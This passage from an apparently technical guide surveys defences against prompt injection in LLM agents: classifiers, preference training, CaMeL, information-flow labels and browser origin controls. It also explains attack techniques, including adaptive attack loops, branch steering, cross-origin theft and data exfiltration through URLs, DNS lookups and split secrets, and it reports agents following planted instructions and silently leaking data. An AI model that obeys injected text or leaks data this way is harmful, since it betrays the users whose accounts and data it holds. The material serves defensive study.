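Prompt Guard 2 did well on Meta's test and badly on Perplexity's because Meta designed it for a narrower job. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that the first version was meant to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal. Without the user's task as context, it raised too many false alarms, so they limited the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques (ways to get a model past its safety rules), such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A polite note asking the assistant to forward a price list falls outside that scope. Meta also offers a 22-million-parameter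 version that takes 19 milliseconds and has 88.7% recall on Meta's English test.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, the Prompt Guard 2 classifier cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the task completion rate fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The researchers tested it on saved records of earlier attacks, most of which used one style of injection.

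BrowseSafe is larger and covers web pages in general. Its training pages include harmless comments, hidden fields and commands that resemble attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that without these examples, a classifier simply memorised the vocabulary of attacks. They describe how it fits into a browser agent:

1. The developer flags every tool that can return text from outside, such as a page reader or a mailbox.
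2. When a flagged tool returns something, the harness sends the raw content to the classifier. It does not send a model's summary, because the attacker's text could have influenced that.
3. The harness splits a long page into pieces and has the classifier score them in parallel, while the main model plans its next step.
4. If any piece scores above the threshold, the harness rejects the whole page.
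5. The harness replaces the page with a notice that explains the block, so that the model doesn't take it for a network fault and try again. The notice leaves out the hostile text.

The fourth step increases false alarms on long pages. If the classifier flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of harmless pages that have ten pieces.

BrowseSafe did almost as well on attack types it hadn't trained on, with an F1 score of 0.863 compared with 0.905 normally. Attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page reduced the score to 0.788. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that about 36% of hostile prompts got past BrowseSafe in a test by the security company Lasso. The classifier missed instructions encoded in Pig Latin or the NATO spelling alphabet, which the main model could still understand.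 A harness can decode common formats before it runs the classifier, but an attacker can invent a code and explain it on the page.

BrowseSafe-Guard uses a different training method. For each attacked page, Chen and colleagues made a clean copy that differs only in the injection. Training on unrelated pages could teach a classifier that, say, forum pages are hostile and news pages are harmless. With pairs, the topic and layout are the same, so they give no clue. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, the training minimises

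½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

Here f is the classifier's score. The first part applies binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard penalty for a wrong label, to each page separately. The second part adds a penalty when the attacked page doesn't score at least m higher than its copy. Softplus makes that penalty change smoothly, and λ sets its weight.

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with general-purpose models prompted to detect injections. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest F1 of these models, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless HTML pages, ten times as many as BrowseSafe-Guard. The large commercial models also cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages. But BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection that supplied the test. Perplexity's own filters gathered most of that collection, so the test also contains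 few attacks of the kind those filters miss.

BrowseSafe-Guard raised over five times as many false alarms on Markdown as on HTML. Many fetch tools convert pages to Markdown, a plain-text format, so a builder should run BrowseSafe-Guard on the HTML before the conversion.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier flags 99% of hostile pages and 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 hostile pages and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About one in 100 of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

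If b is the share of pages that are hostile, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is rb / (rb + a(1 − b)). Improving recall would hardly help, because r is already close to 1. To make half the alarms real, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than its current rate. At the current rate, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real if eight pages per million were hostile, as Khodayari and colleagues found.

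Perplexity's records show the same problem in a working product. Between September 2025 and September 2026, its classifier flagged about 603,000 of the pages that its browser agent read. The team added a sample of pages that matched its patterns, removed duplicates, and had three large models vote on whether each page held a working injection. Only 58,036 of 1.09 million pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. Perplexity may have chosen a sensitive threshold on purpose, since a missed attack does more harm than an unnecessary check.

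What the harness does after an alarm should depend on what a false one costs:

- **Blocking** the page works when the agent can use another. If the glassware assistant opens 30 harmless pages, it has a 26% chance of losing at least one, and it can usually find the price elsewhere. Stopping the whole task at each alarm would ruin a quarter of its comparisons.
- **Warning** the user works badly. After dozens of false warnings, most people will click through the real one.
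- **Logging** doesn't interrupt anyone, but no one will read 10,000 entries. Staff can group them by site and start with the highest scores.

A second model can check the flagged pages. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 80% of attacked HTML pages and 4% of clean ones. If its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, it would confirm 79 of the 99 real alarms and 403 of the 9,999 false ones, so about one in six confirmed alarms would be real. The actual share would be lower, because a page that misleads one model is more likely to mislead another. The second check adds little expense because it covers only about 1% of pages.

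### Training the model itself

The last defense is to train the model to follow its user's instructions over injected ones. *SecAlign* (2024) does this with existing methods for training a model's preferences. Given a prompt that contains an injection, the model learns to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the injected one. People don't have to label any examples, because the program that inserts the injection can also mark which answer is right.

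*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives an improved recipe:

1. Take an example with an instruction and some data, such as "list the prices" and a supplier's price list.
2. Take a second example, such as "translate this sentence" and a sentence, and insert it into the price list at a random position. If it always came last, the model might learn to ignore the end of every document.
3. Have the original model answer each example separately. The list of prices becomes the preferred answer, and the translation becomes the rejected one.
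4. Train a copy of the model on many such cases with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For a prompt x, preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ).

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original to list the prices and less likely to translate the sentence. Because the original model wrote both answers, training changes little about how the model writes otherwise. The finished model takes no longer to answer than before.

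The firm can't train a hosted model this way, though it can choose one whose developer has done something similar. A trained model also learns to ignore only instructions that resemble those in its training, and attackers will look for ones that don't.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and revise the attack until it works (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Developers had mostly evaluated these defences with fixed lists of known attacks.

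The researchers' automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate injections, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to propose more. One version uses the model's gradients, another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third has a language model rewrite the most successful candidates. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people.

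The table shows attack success rates for five of the defences. The fixed-attack figure for Prompt Guard 2 comes from Meta, and the one for PIGuard, a similar classifier, comes from *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark. The tests used different models and tasks, so the table does not rank the defences.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting with delimiters | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
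| Prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

The other seven defenses did no better. Attacks on two more classifiers, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, succeeded over 90% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case. So did Data Sentinel, which tests whether a page distracts a second model from repeating a secret word. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for tool calls that still happen. Attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time, and 95% when they used knowledge of how it works. The best attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, two defenses against jailbreaks, succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

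Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a company policy or as a step the user's task required. A classifier can't flag such text without also flagging many real policies and procedures. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several classifiers didn't solve this problem.

The attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, saw the score after every attempt. Real attackers may lack these advantages. Seeing the score is realistic for Prompt Guard 2 and BrowseSafe, because anyone can download them and practise in private. It is less realistic for a secret classifier on a company's server, although an attacker can often point the same product at a test page and watch what it does.

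### Tests with newer models

Several groups repeated the exercise in 2026. AutoDojo uses a few language model queries instead of a large search, yet still raised PIGuard's failure rate from zero to 28.0% with GPT-4o mini as the agent.

Chen and colleagues started from injections on real websites and gave their attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. After each failure, one model examined what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection.

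| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 have similar results in the first column, but Kimi K2 was much easier to attack. The last column covers attacks meant to cause actions, such as changing files or sending messages, rather than distort the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted these attacks much better.

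A model may also follow an injection that it can detect. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when the researchers asked it separately. Running the model separately as a detector can therefore catch attacks that it would follow as an agent.

The strongest current models resist most human attackers, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in November 2026 that automated attacks still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they ran teams of AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. The agents tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't pass by recognising that an action was dangerous. The attacks worked even against models rated as robust in earlier tests, and more capable attackers did better. The team had switched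 off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results apply to the models' own resistance, not to Google's finished products.

Some developers now include an adaptive attacker in training. In *CoDeL* (2026), for example, attack and defence evolve together. This addresses a criticism by Nasr and colleagues, who argue from experience with image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't carry over to new ones. But this kind of training can only prepare a model for attacks that the training attacker can find.

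*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive test in which an attacker tried to extract secrets from a model protected in nine different ways. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This task is easier than classifying web pages, because the filter looked for secrets in the output and didn't have to judge what a stranger's text was meant to do.

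### How far to rely on these guards

The best argument for keeping detectors is that most attackers don't adapt. The real injections in BrowseSafe++ succeeded at most 4% of the time in their original form, and a classifier that costs $0.18 per 1,000 pages would remove many of those that succeed. To do better, an attacker has to experiment, which takes money and effort and may leave traces in logs. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences but still call detectors a "useful—but limited" component.

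The argument against relying on these defences is that an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that most defences in use are probabilistic and that adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated them. *Building Browser Agents* concludes that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. That is right for irreversible actions, but an occasional distorted answer may be tolerable in a price comparison that a person will read.

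The glassware firm can use all of these guards without much expense. The harness should scan the original HTML, then remove hidden text, convert the page and put the result between random tags. If the classifier flags a page, the harness should drop it and let the assistant try another supplier. It should also stop the assistant from sending mail for the rest of that task, because a site with one injection may contain others that the classifier missed. If the flag was a false alarm, the user then has to click once to send a draft.

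## Limiting what a misled agent can do

If a hostile page gets past the classifier and the glassware assistant follows its instructions, the damage depends on what the assistant can do at that moment. When the model that reads the page can also send mail, the page's author can use it to send mail. Some designs prevent the model that reads pages from taking such actions. Others track where each piece of data came from, restrict the agent to a few websites, or have a person approve risky steps.

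### A planner that never reads the page

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A planner takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never reads anything that a stranger wrote. A reader takes in the web pages and the mail, but has no tools and no secrets. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how the reader's output goes into named variables, and the planner works with the names alone. The glassware comparison would run like this:

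1. The planner calls the search tool. The harness stores the results as RESULTS and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the reader to find three suppliers' price lists in RESULTS, then calls the fetch tool on the addresses without seeing them. The harness checks each address as usual and stores the pages.
3. The planner asks the reader to compare the prices. The harness stores the answer as COMPARISON.
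4. The planner calls the mail tool with the colleague's address, which the user typed, and COMPARISON as the body. The harness inserts the text as the message leaves.

Suppose one supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's mail. The reader may follow it, but can only output text. The planner never receives that text, so the instruction can't prompt it to open the mailbox. The attacker can still falsify the prices or insert a phishing link into the message.

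This fails if an important argument comes from untrusted text. Suppose the user says the address is in the meeting notes instead of typing it. The reader has to extract it, and anyone who can edit the notes can make the reader return a different address. The planner then carries out exactly the steps the user wanted, but sends the comparison to the attacker.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw in Willison's design and published a stricter version, CaMeL, in 2025. CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. For this task, the end of the program might be:

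```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the colleague's address", notes)
send_mail(to=address, body=comparison)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and its arguments, then allows or refuses it. Here the address came from notes that other people can edit, so a policy that permits mail only to trusted recipients blocks the program's last line. The harness can then ask the user what to do.

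The split also helps with privacy. The planner's provider never receives the pages or the mail, so a firm could use a hosted planner and run a smaller reader on its own machine.

### What CaMeL costs and what it cannot do

Almost no attack in AgentDojo gets through CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists its published results, with the share of tasks completed in each of the benchmark's four settings:

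| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |

The travel column shows how much depends on the model, which must write a working program without seeing any results. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that all 629 attacks failed in a rerun of CaMeL's released code, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

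CaMeL can't do a task whose steps are written in untrusted text. A program can branch on a reader's answer if the planner foresaw the possible answers, but it can't take new instructions from a file. Such requests are common. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. The glassware assistant would have the same trouble with "order from the cheapest supplier, following the instructions on its site".

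Browsers are harder still, because the planner has to decide where to click without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write out every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or a login page. At each step, the program asks the reader what is on the screen, compares the answer with a prediction, and takes the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

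An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies don't help much here because "click at this point", unlike "send mail", has no fixed meaning.

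False data can also mislead agents outside browsers. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that contain no instructions. Some imitate the separators between records so that the model extracts the wrong value. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, and 23.1% against CaMeL with normal policies. CaMeL's strict mode stopped them all. In that mode, a value also counts as untrusted if untrusted data decided which branch of the program produced it. The researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a benchmark.

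CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents call one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator's request to the messaging agent contained a summary of the database, including an instruction that an attacker had planted there. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the instruction and mailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels.

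### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label that gives its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and its confidentiality (the set of people or sites that may read it). Only those allowed to read both of two values may read anything made from them, and the result is trusted only if both values are. A comparison based on a public price list and a private quotation is therefore untrusted, and as private as the quotation.

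Two rules use these labels:

- **Integrity:** an action with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Confidentiality:** data may go only to a place where everyone who can see it is among the permitted readers.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies these rules while the planner works step by step, without a complete plan in advance. The harness hides a result only if revealing it would make the label of the planner's context stricter. If the next step depends on hidden text, the planner can query an isolated model that must choose from a fixed set of answers. For the request "if there's a meeting request in my mail, put it in the calendar", the planner receives only a yes or no on whether there is one. A stranger who controls the answer can only switch it between yes and no, so they can't use it to pass the planner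 an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their corrected count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded because the planner sometimes read hidden text. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
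| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding the rules to an ordinary agent prevents it from doing most work, because the first untrusted page taints everything afterwards. Hiding untrusted content restores some of the lost ability, and a stronger model, o1, restored more.

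The rules track data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can infer from its behaviour. If the assistant opens a supplier's page only when the mailbox contains a complaint about that supplier, the visit reveals the complaint.

### SPIDES

Email is easy to label because its headers show who sent and received each message, but web pages have no equivalent. A shop's page mixes its own buttons with customers' reviews and the user's saved card, all from one origin. The browser's tools are also ambiguous, because a click may open a link or delete an account. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to solve both problems.

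The user keeps a list of trusted origins and has accounts only on those. The operators of the listed sites add labels to the HTML. For example, a shop can mark reviews as untrusted and a card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Unmarked text on a listed site counts as trusted and public, and everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public. Like FIDES, the harness replaces text with a variable if revealing it would tighten the label of the planner's context. The planner can have an isolated model process the variable, or it can read the hidden text directly and accept the stricter label for the rest of the session.

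Before each browser action, the harness applies a rule:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the page, wait, switch tabs | Always allow |
| Click, open an address or submit a form on a listed site | Allow if nothing untrusted influenced the action |
| Do the same on any other site, or fill in a form anywhere without submitting it | Allow if nothing untrusted influenced the action, or if the site may read all the data involved |
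| Run code in the page | Always block |

If an action fails its rule, the harness prompts the user. The rules are stricter on listed sites because an action there can use the user's account.

Suppose the glassware assistant sends its comparison through a webmail site that is on the list, but the suppliers' sites are not. The suppliers' pages arrive as variables, and an isolated model writes the comparison. The assistant opens a draft while its context is still trusted. It then has to look at the comparison, which makes its context untrusted, because SPIDES doesn't let the isolated model's output go straight into a browser action. The assistant may still type the text into the draft, since the text is public, but the harness asks the user before the assistant clicks "Send". If the assistant had looked at the comparison before opening the draft, the harness would have asked more often.

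To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 470 pages and labelled every element. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which move data between sites, and 56 attacks. For the 50 attacks that used instructions, they assumed the model would obey, so once the planner had read the attacker's text, the test software replaced its next actions with the attacker's. The table gives the range over five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some figures combine results that the researchers published for separate groups of tasks or attacks.

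| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

With two of the models, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. One reason is that the model provider's safety filters blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept such text from reaching the planner. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as the unprotected agent.

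Zverev and colleagues argue that SOPGuard, an earlier system, misses harm within a single site because it asks the user only before data moves from one origin to another. In one attack, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery address into the public profile. SOPGuard let this through in all 25 runs, while SPIDES stopped it every time because its rules don't let an agent influenced by untrusted text click "Save changes". SOPGuard also asked the user 33 times over 25 runs of a harmless task, copying a product's name from one site to another.

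*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), the paper that introduced SOPGuard, reports a violation rate of zero on its own benchmark. This does not contradict the poor result here, because that benchmark counted only flows between origins.

UCM hides untrusted text from the planner but lets short answers about that text through, and attacks using false data succeeded in 43% to 63% of attempts. Another system, ceLLMate, blocks requests that fall outside a policy for the task, but it does not track whether untrusted text influenced the requests it allows.

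The zero for SPIDES depends on the tests' assumption that users can always tell a harmful request from a harmless one. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. The result also depends on perfect labels, which the researchers wrote for their own sites. Real operators would have to add labels and keep them correct as pages change, which Zverev and colleagues compare to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. Even with correct labels, the confidentiality rule treats a whole site as one reader, so it can't distinguish the colleague from an attacker who uses the same webmail service.

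### Using what the browser already knows

Iqbal doubts that operators will write such labels, because sites have been slow to adopt even established security features. INTACT, Iqbal's system from the same month, works out the origin of each element itself by recording which script created or changed it. It treats everything from third parties as untrusted.

INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, with a log of the steps so far but no text from the other elements. The model can propose an action only on that element, and the harness accepts only what that kind of element can do in a browser. A link can open a page and a button can submit a form, but a paragraph can do neither. If a paragraph tells the agent to fetch another address, the harness rejects the action even if the model proposes it. The harness also asks the user before any action on a third party's element.

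Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 captured real pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got past the planner, compared with 73.1% with a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Showing the model one element at a time disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent down, although sending elements in parallel could reduce the delay.

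These figures can't be compared with those for SPIDES, because the attacks and pages differ, and Iqbal counts requests for consent while Zverev and colleagues count completed harm. INTACT needs no cooperation from websites and is closer to something a builder could use on today's web. But it trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, which can include customers' reviews, and it covers one page at a time, whereas SPIDES follows data from site to site.

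### Why the same-origin policy stops working

Since 1995, the same-origin policy has prevented a page's scripts from reading another site's page, even when the first page displays the other in a frame. The user can read both pages and copy text between them, and so can a browser agent with the user's access. A page that misleads the agent into copying text from another site can therefore obtain data that its own scripts can't read.

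*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attack in which an advertisement in a frame contains an instruction for any agent that summarises the page. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both the page and the frame, follows the instruction, and types the summary into a self-submitting form in the advertisement. A hostile page can also try to steal private content from a frame inside it, but modern sites often prevent such content from loading in frames.

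The University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. The table combines their results with the vendors' replies. Perplexity's reply comes from a later university announcement, and the others come from the paper.

| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks | Reads hidden passwords | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
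| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | yes | yes | if logged in | Declined the report |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | yes | None |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no | Thoughtful response |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no | Declined the report |
| Brave Leo | no | no | no | Thoughtful response |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no | Thoughtful response |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | None |

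The theft worked in both directions on Atlas in agent mode. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. Claude, Gemini and Comet could carry out the same steps, but refused the researchers' simple attempts to make them follow a page's instructions. The researchers did not try to write better injections. They argue that on these four browsers, the separation between websites is now only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Claude for Chrome carries an extra risk because it can run scripts in any page or frame.

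An agent's memory can mix information from different websites even without injected instructions. Suppose the user visits a phishing site that gives a false telephone number for a bank. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time, then repeat the number weeks later, when its memory no longer shows where the number came from.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid such browsers for now. The browsers may have changed since the tests, but the safest ones were safe mostly because they could do little. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. That would stop the advertisement attack but not the attack on the social network profile, which stayed within one origin.

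### Chrome's origin sets and its critic

Google described its approach in December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Each task has two lists of websites, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may only read the sites on one list, but may read, click and type on the sites on the other. Chrome doesn't show frames from unlisted sites to the model. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate model that has not seen any web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task.

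For the glassware comparison, the suppliers' sites would be readable and the webmail site writable. A hostile supplier could not send the agent to the user's bank or have it type last month's mail into a form on the supplier's site. If the task also required filling in that supplier's quotation form, the site would be writable, and the supplier could have the agent type the mail there.

Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the writable list. This fits the Washington result a few weeks later, when Chrome's agent still read frames from other origins. Iqbal points out that hiding frames would not block text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance, or how well that judgement withstands an attacker.

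Chrome's other new component, the User Alignment Critic, is a model isolated from unfiltered web pages. Chrome's planner does read those pages, so Google put the critic after it. The critic receives a description of each proposed action and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The planner then tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

The critic doesn't read the page's text directly, so it is harder to mislead than a classifier that does. But it is still a model, and it knows little about the page. It should notice if the agent suddenly opens the mailbox during a price comparison, but it is less likely to catch an attack that fits the task, such as a false price that makes the agent order from the wrong supplier.

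### Asking the user

All these designs sometimes ask a person to decide. CaMeL can ask when a recipient is unknown, SPIDES when an action breaks a rule, and INTACT when an action involves a third party. Chrome's agent asks before it opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also designed to ask before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, but it can miss these actions because it relies on a model to recognise them.

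Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the harm is visible in the request. Most people would question a message to an address they don't know, or a payment for something they didn't order. They are less likely to notice a false price in a comparison they asked for, since checking it would mean doing the research again.

People also approve requests without reading them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010, including studies of browsers' phishing warnings and Windows permission prompts, which found that users often miss or ignore warnings and grow careless when prompts are frequent. Those studies predate AI agents, so they don't show how often people wrongly approve an agent's request, but people using agents face similar or worse conditions. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 requests per task, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests,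 nearly all of them harmless. Experts can make mistakes too. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from a flight.

One response is to predict whether the user would grant access. In a 2026 study listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, researchers examined what influences users' decisions about agents' access to data, then trained a model to make those decisions. This reduces the number of prompts but replaces a person's judgement with another probabilistic check.

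If the glassware firm requires the user's approval only for sending the message, approval requests stay rare. The harness should write each request from the tool call, showing the full address, the attachments and the text. If the assistant's model writes the request instead, an injection that has misled the model can also mislead the person who approves it.

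## Stopping private data from leaving in outgoing requests

Suppose the glassware assistant reads a private quotation in the mailbox, then opens a supplier's page containing an instruction to check for a discount at an address that includes the quoted price. The address is on the public web, so it passes the SSRF check, and the attacker can read the price in the server's log.

The user is unlikely to notice a leak. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that a user who approves a web search tool approves every URL it requests from then on, and that agent interfaces usually truncate long URLs. The agent's answer can also look normal. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put a secret into the input of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and had it summarise hostile pages. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of those runs the summary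 gave no sign of it. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

### Where a request can hold data

| Place | What sends it | How the attacker receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Path or query of a URL | Fetch tool or browser | The web server's log |
| Hostname | Any program that looks up the name | The log of the attacker's DNS server |
| Image address | The user's chat window or mail program | The web server's log |
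| Link in a chat message | A messaging app that shows previews | The web server's log |
| Form | Browser | The submitted text |

Hostnames are an easily overlooked way for private data to leak. The owner of a domain can run the DNS server for every name under it, so private text placed in front of the domain reaches that server during the lookup, before any web request. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way to get data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access there but, according to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, DNS lookups still worked. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no sign that anyone had exploited it.

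An address check for SSRF can cause the same leak, because it looks up the hostname before deciding whether to allow the request. The lookup can send the data out even if the check then refuses the request. Any rule about permitted names therefore has to run before the lookup.

An agent can leak data through images and link previews without fetching anything itself, because the recipient's software loads the addresses the agent writes into a message. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison explains that images in those messages could leak data when the user opened the messages. PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw has a similar problem by default when people talk to it through Telegram, because Telegram fetches a preview of any link the agent writes.

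### Scanning outgoing text for known secrets

The harness holds the search key and the mailbox token, so it can check every outgoing URL, header and body for those exact values. It can also look for strings that match the formats of other keys, as a redaction tool does. This works well against accidents, such as a script that puts a key in the wrong request. It does little to protect the contents of the mailbox, because a quoted price or a colleague's address has no format to search for.

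An attacker can also have the model encode the secret before sending it. A filter that flagged every encoded value would raise many false alarms because, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes, ordinary applications routinely encode URL parameters.

Lan and colleagues tested two filters in 30 runs each. One blocked URLs containing words such as "password" or "token", and the other blocked long parameters that looked random. Nothing leaked in either test, but it is hard to attribute this to the filters. They run after the model has chosen its request, so they shouldn't change how often the model tries to leak data. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% with the word filter and to zero with the randomness filter. The paper's example key also scores only about 3.8 bits per character, below the randomness filter's threshold of 4.

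Splitting a secret defeats filters that examine one request at a time. When the hostile page told the agent to send a key in four pieces, each request held only a few characters, which could pass for an ordinary tracking code. By the team's measure, sensitive data appeared in the first request in 97% of normal attacks and 26% of split ones. The size of that drop is doubtful because the published figure for the first three requests is lower than the figure for the first alone, which is impossible under the measure's definition. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. The agent sent something in 60% to 90% of split attacks, depending on where the instruction was, compared with at least 97% of normal ones.

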